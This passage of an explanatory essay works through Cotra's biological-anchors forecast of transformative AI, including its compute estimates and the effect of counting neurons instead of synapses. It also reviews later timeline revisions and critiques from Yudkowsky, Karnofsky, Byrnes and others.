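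She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, with midpoints of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. The calculation for a medium horizon is:

N = 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴

Training FLOPs = 10¹⁶ × 32,000 seconds × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵

Cotra gave each input a probability range instead of a single value, and the median of her results was somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴.

### The other three anchors

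The lifetime anchor needs no horizon length or parameter count. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs

An H100 at full speed would also take about 32 years to do this.

Cotra thought 10²⁴ was much too low. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, on 10,000 lifetimes of play, yet neither was transformative. Evolution may also have given babies some knowledge from birth, such as a rough sense of how objects move. She therefore raised the median by a factor of about 1,000. She then ruled out anything below the 10²³ FLOPs used for AlphaStar and reduced the probability of anything below 10²⁷, reasoning that if so little were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. This brought the median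 to 10²⁸.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated all the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOPs

The 10⁴ FLOP/s figure is also based on synapses, of which *C. elegans* has about 7,500. Nematodes are a reasonable choice because, by her figures, all those alive today together do slightly more computation than all living people.

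The genome anchor uses the same F as the neural network anchors but gives the model only 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution found the brain by searching through compact genomes, not through every possible arrangement of synapses. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of FLOPs per second. She also calculated that, if the idea were right, training a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $2 million, yet nobody had trained one.

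| Anchor | What determines the training computation | Median FLOPs, using 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-level speed, genome-sized parameter count, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
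| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The estimate of the human brain's computing capacity affects anchors that carry 80% of the forecast's weight. But the medians of these anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how much experience a model needs.

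### From a training budget to a year

The budgets assume 2020 algorithms, so the next step is to estimate how quickly the required computation will fall and how quickly people will be able to buy more. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explanation of the method by the AI research group Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

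For the medium-horizon anchor, for example, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would cut the training requirement by at most a factor of 1,000, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOPs, and would reach that limit by 2040. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOPs in 2020. If the price halved ten times by 2045, a dollar would buy about 10²⁰. The training run would then cost about $300 billion, or 1% of a $30 trillion economy, so it would become affordable around 2045.

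Cotra repeated the calculation for every anchor and year, then combined the results using her weights. Her model gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### What changing the unit does to the date

The simplest way to base Cotra's estimate on neurons is to count one event per neuron in place of every 2,200 synaptic events and keep everything else in the 10¹⁵ figure. The brain's estimated speed then drops to 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s and the lifetime total to 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which an H100 could do in about five days. If she had instead modeled every neuron with the seven-layer network that imitates a pyramidal cell, the brain would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s and a lifetime would come to 10³⁰ FLOPs, which would take a million H100s 32 years.

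The neural network anchors are more sensitive to the brain figure because it affects them twice. A tenfold increase in the figure makes both F and P ten times larger, and the larger P multiplies the required experience by 10^0.8, or about 6.3. Training computation therefore rises 63-fold. The genome anchor's parameter count is fixed, so its training computation rises only tenfold, like the lifetime anchor's.

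How many years this adds depends on how fast effective computation grows, meaning the computation a lab can buy multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 imply growth of about 2.5 times a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, gives 3.6 for her assumptions, perhaps because she expected faster growth before 2025. It also cites Epoch AI measurements that put actual growth at 10.7 times a year. Labs used 3.6 times as much computation each year, and better algorithms made each FLOP about three times as useful.

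| Change to the brain figure | Anchors | Change in training FLOPs | Years at 2.5 times a year | Years at 3.6 times | Years at 10.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons instead of synapses | Lifetime, genome | 2,200 times lower | 8 earlier | 6 earlier | 3 earlier |
| Neurons instead of synapses | Neural networks | 1 million times lower | 15 earlier | 11 earlier | 6 earlier |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵ | Lifetime, genome | 1 million times higher | 15 later | 11 later | 6 later |
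| 10²¹ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵ | Neural networks | 60 billion times higher | 27 later | 19 later | 10 later |

These shifts assume constant growth and no lower or upper limits on the forecast. The neuron figure would move Cotra's dates less than the table shows, because she had ruled out budgets that companies had already spent. With 10²¹ FLOP/s, the delay would be longer than shown. The medium-horizon anchor would need about 2 × 10⁴⁵ FLOPs, 20,000 times the evolution anchor, and her limits on spending and chip prices would put that out of reach this century.

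The relevant count for the evolution anchor is that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 25 times as many synapses. Counting neurons instead of synapses would therefore bring the date forward by only 3.5 years, assuming growth of 2.5 times a year.

Counting neurons doesn't always give a low figure, either. Updating every neuron each millisecond with Izhikevich's model takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which leaves Cotra's forecast unchanged. The forecast date depends on the total number of operations, so changing the unit makes no difference if the computation assigned to each unit changes to compensate.

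### How the forecast has fared

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She now thought that automating AI research alone would be enough to transform the world, because the resulting systems could automate everything else. Efficient learning therefore mattered less, which made short horizons more plausible. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how many FLOPs a dollar bought in 2020.

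In 2023 Tom Davidson, who had worked with Cotra's framework, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and the model gave 2030.

Most of the error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers could work directly on improving image classifiers but not on a model that nobody had built. At the measured rate, a threefold improvement each year, the computation needed halves about every eight months. According to Astral Codex Ten, the rates differ because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier models still had many. Cotra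 had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the forecast.

The growth rate mattered much more than Cotra's guess about the brain. Growing 10.7 times a year instead of 2.5 makes the total about two million times larger after ten years, a far bigger change than most of the corrections neuroscientists have proposed to Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The measured rates also show where the largest training runs stand in relation to the anchors. Astral Codex Ten puts GPT-3 at about 10²³ FLOPs in 2020. Growth of 3.6 times a year would bring the largest run of 2026 to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 200 times the computation a brain does in 32 years. With today's better algorithms, that run would do as much as 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOPs did in 2020, which is the number to compare with Cotra's medians:

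| Anchor | Median, using 2020 methods | Year the largest run reaches it at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2025 |
| Short-horizon network | 10³¹ | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2031 |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2037 |

The later dates are doubtful because spending can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely. But the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra considered the most likely, gives a date close to Crox's 2030.

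The evaluation organisation METR, where Cotra now works, measures these systems by the length of the tasks they complete about half the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. In November, METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

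Astral Codex Ten argues that such results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since models can already do tasks lasting seconds or minutes without being transformative. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs for each lesson during training. Cotra thought that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer tasks. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do a day's work, that supports the short-horizon anchor.

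### Does the brain's computation say anything about AI's?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2021 that this approach was mistaken. He thought brains and computers use computation so differently that you can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. Moravec's figure for the brain could have been right and his date would still have been wrong, because nobody knew how to turn that much computation into intelligence. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's inputs had the same flaw and might not even describe the first successful design. He expected a model like GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even if it were scaled up to the size of a brain. He also pointed out that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI about 30 years from when they are writing, as Cotra had.

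Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the forecast as a rough limit on how long transformative AI will take. If a very wasteful way of building it becomes affordable in 2050, somebody may well have found a cheaper way by then, but the wasteful way is available even if nobody has. New methods that Cotra didn't foresee would therefore only bring the date forward. Karnofsky added that people who expected AI sooner for other reasons shouldn't change their minds because of her report. He also didn't mind the comparison with Moravec, whose dates he thought impressive for a forecast made in 1988.

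This argument depends on the wasteful way working, which Yudkowsky doubted. The results of six years of scaling count against that doubt. The largest runs now use roughly 2,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, and models have kept improving, though their makers have also added other kinds of training. Yudkowsky was closer on the date, since he thought advanced AI would probably arrive well before 2050. He expected a new approach to produce it first, but forecasts have shortened because of faster progress with the existing one.

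Cotra treated 2050 as a central estimate, not purely as an upper limit. She thought a lack of data, testing or legal approval could delay transformative AI even after companies could afford the computation, and that new methods could bring it forward. She judged that these effects roughly cancelled, so she left the estimate at 2050. Early arrival would make a central estimate wrong, but not an upper limit. However, an upper limit alone couldn't have given people much reason to expect AI around 2050 rather than 2030.

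Carlsmith's figure is likewise an estimate of what is probably enough, so replacing 10¹⁵ with 10²¹ FLOP/s only loosens the limit. But using the neuron figure instead tightens it, which would be a serious mistake if the brain needs its synapses.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued that Cotra gave too little weight to the lifetime anchor. Evolution produced the brain's learning rules, and a person uses them to acquire nearly all their knowledge and skills over a few decades. In AI, programmers do evolution's part by writing the learning algorithm. They didn't have to repeat evolution's search to invent the algorithms behind today's models, and they don't need to now. If researchers found learning rules as good as the brain's, a training run would need about as much computation as a brain performs during childhood.

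Cotra's main reason for doubting this was that such a run was already affordable in 2020 and nobody had produced transformative AI with it. Byrnes thinks the right algorithm was missing, so the failure is little evidence of how much computation that algorithm would need. Her other reason was that existing models needed far more examples than people do, but this may not be true of models with better learning rules. The weakness in Byrnes's case is that it gives no date, because nobody can extrapolate when researchers will find an algorithm they don't yet understand, whereas chip prices and spending follow trends.

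Today's models make the comparison look less far-fetched than it did in 2020. Kimi K2's training took roughly 2 to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, not far above the unadjusted lifetime figure. But K2 trained on thousands of times more text than a person encounters, so it learned less efficiently than Byrnes had in mind.

Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the long, complicated report depended on one or two assumptions. He thought the crucial one was that chips would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the weak evidence on algorithms only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. Both criticisms have held up well. If Cotra had used ranges, a formal test of which inputs mattered most would probably have identified algorithmic progress,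 and the model would have given more probability to early dates.

### What forecasters use now

Forecasters have kept Cotra's idea of effective computation but mostly stopped using the brain to estimate how much of it advanced AI needs. The AI Futures Project's model predicts when AI will fully automate coding, defined as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. The project set the effective computation required by extending METR's measurements of task length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two large weaknesses of this method. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up as computation grows. They therefore added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and preferred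 the latter.

A METR investigation published in November 2026 changed these forecasts considerably. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra explains why AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more computation as well as better algorithms, so doubling its overall pace means finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so this requires four to nine times as much labour. Since each improvement is harder to find than the last, she guesses that the figure is now about ten. A simple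 extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year, though she describes the calculation as very uncertain.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines several extrapolations of this kind to forecast when an AI could replace all of a company's human researchers. Extending the trend in how well AI systems choose research directions gives a date by the end of 2027, extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. The forecasters expect such an AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the researchers would arrive before 2029.

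None of these methods uses an estimate of the brain's computing power. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews similar evidence, including AI revenue, METR's graph and the automation of AI research. It also covers AI's continued difficulty in running a business, which points towards longer timelines. Researchers can now observe how AI's abilities change with more computation, so they have less need to guess from the brain, which used to be their only example of intelligence.

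Brain comparisons are still useful for some narrower questions. Hardware seems unlikely to be the obstacle, because the largest training runs already use around 200 times the computation of a human upbringing, by Carlsmith's estimate. People also need far less text than models do, which suggests that much better learning algorithms are possible. The full anchors would become more useful again if current methods stalled, since forecasters would then need to estimate how much more computation a brute-force approach might take. The choice of unit would also matter more if growth slowed. Switching the neural network anchors from synapses to neurons moves the date by about six years at the recent growth rate, but by fifteen at the slower rate Cotra assumed.
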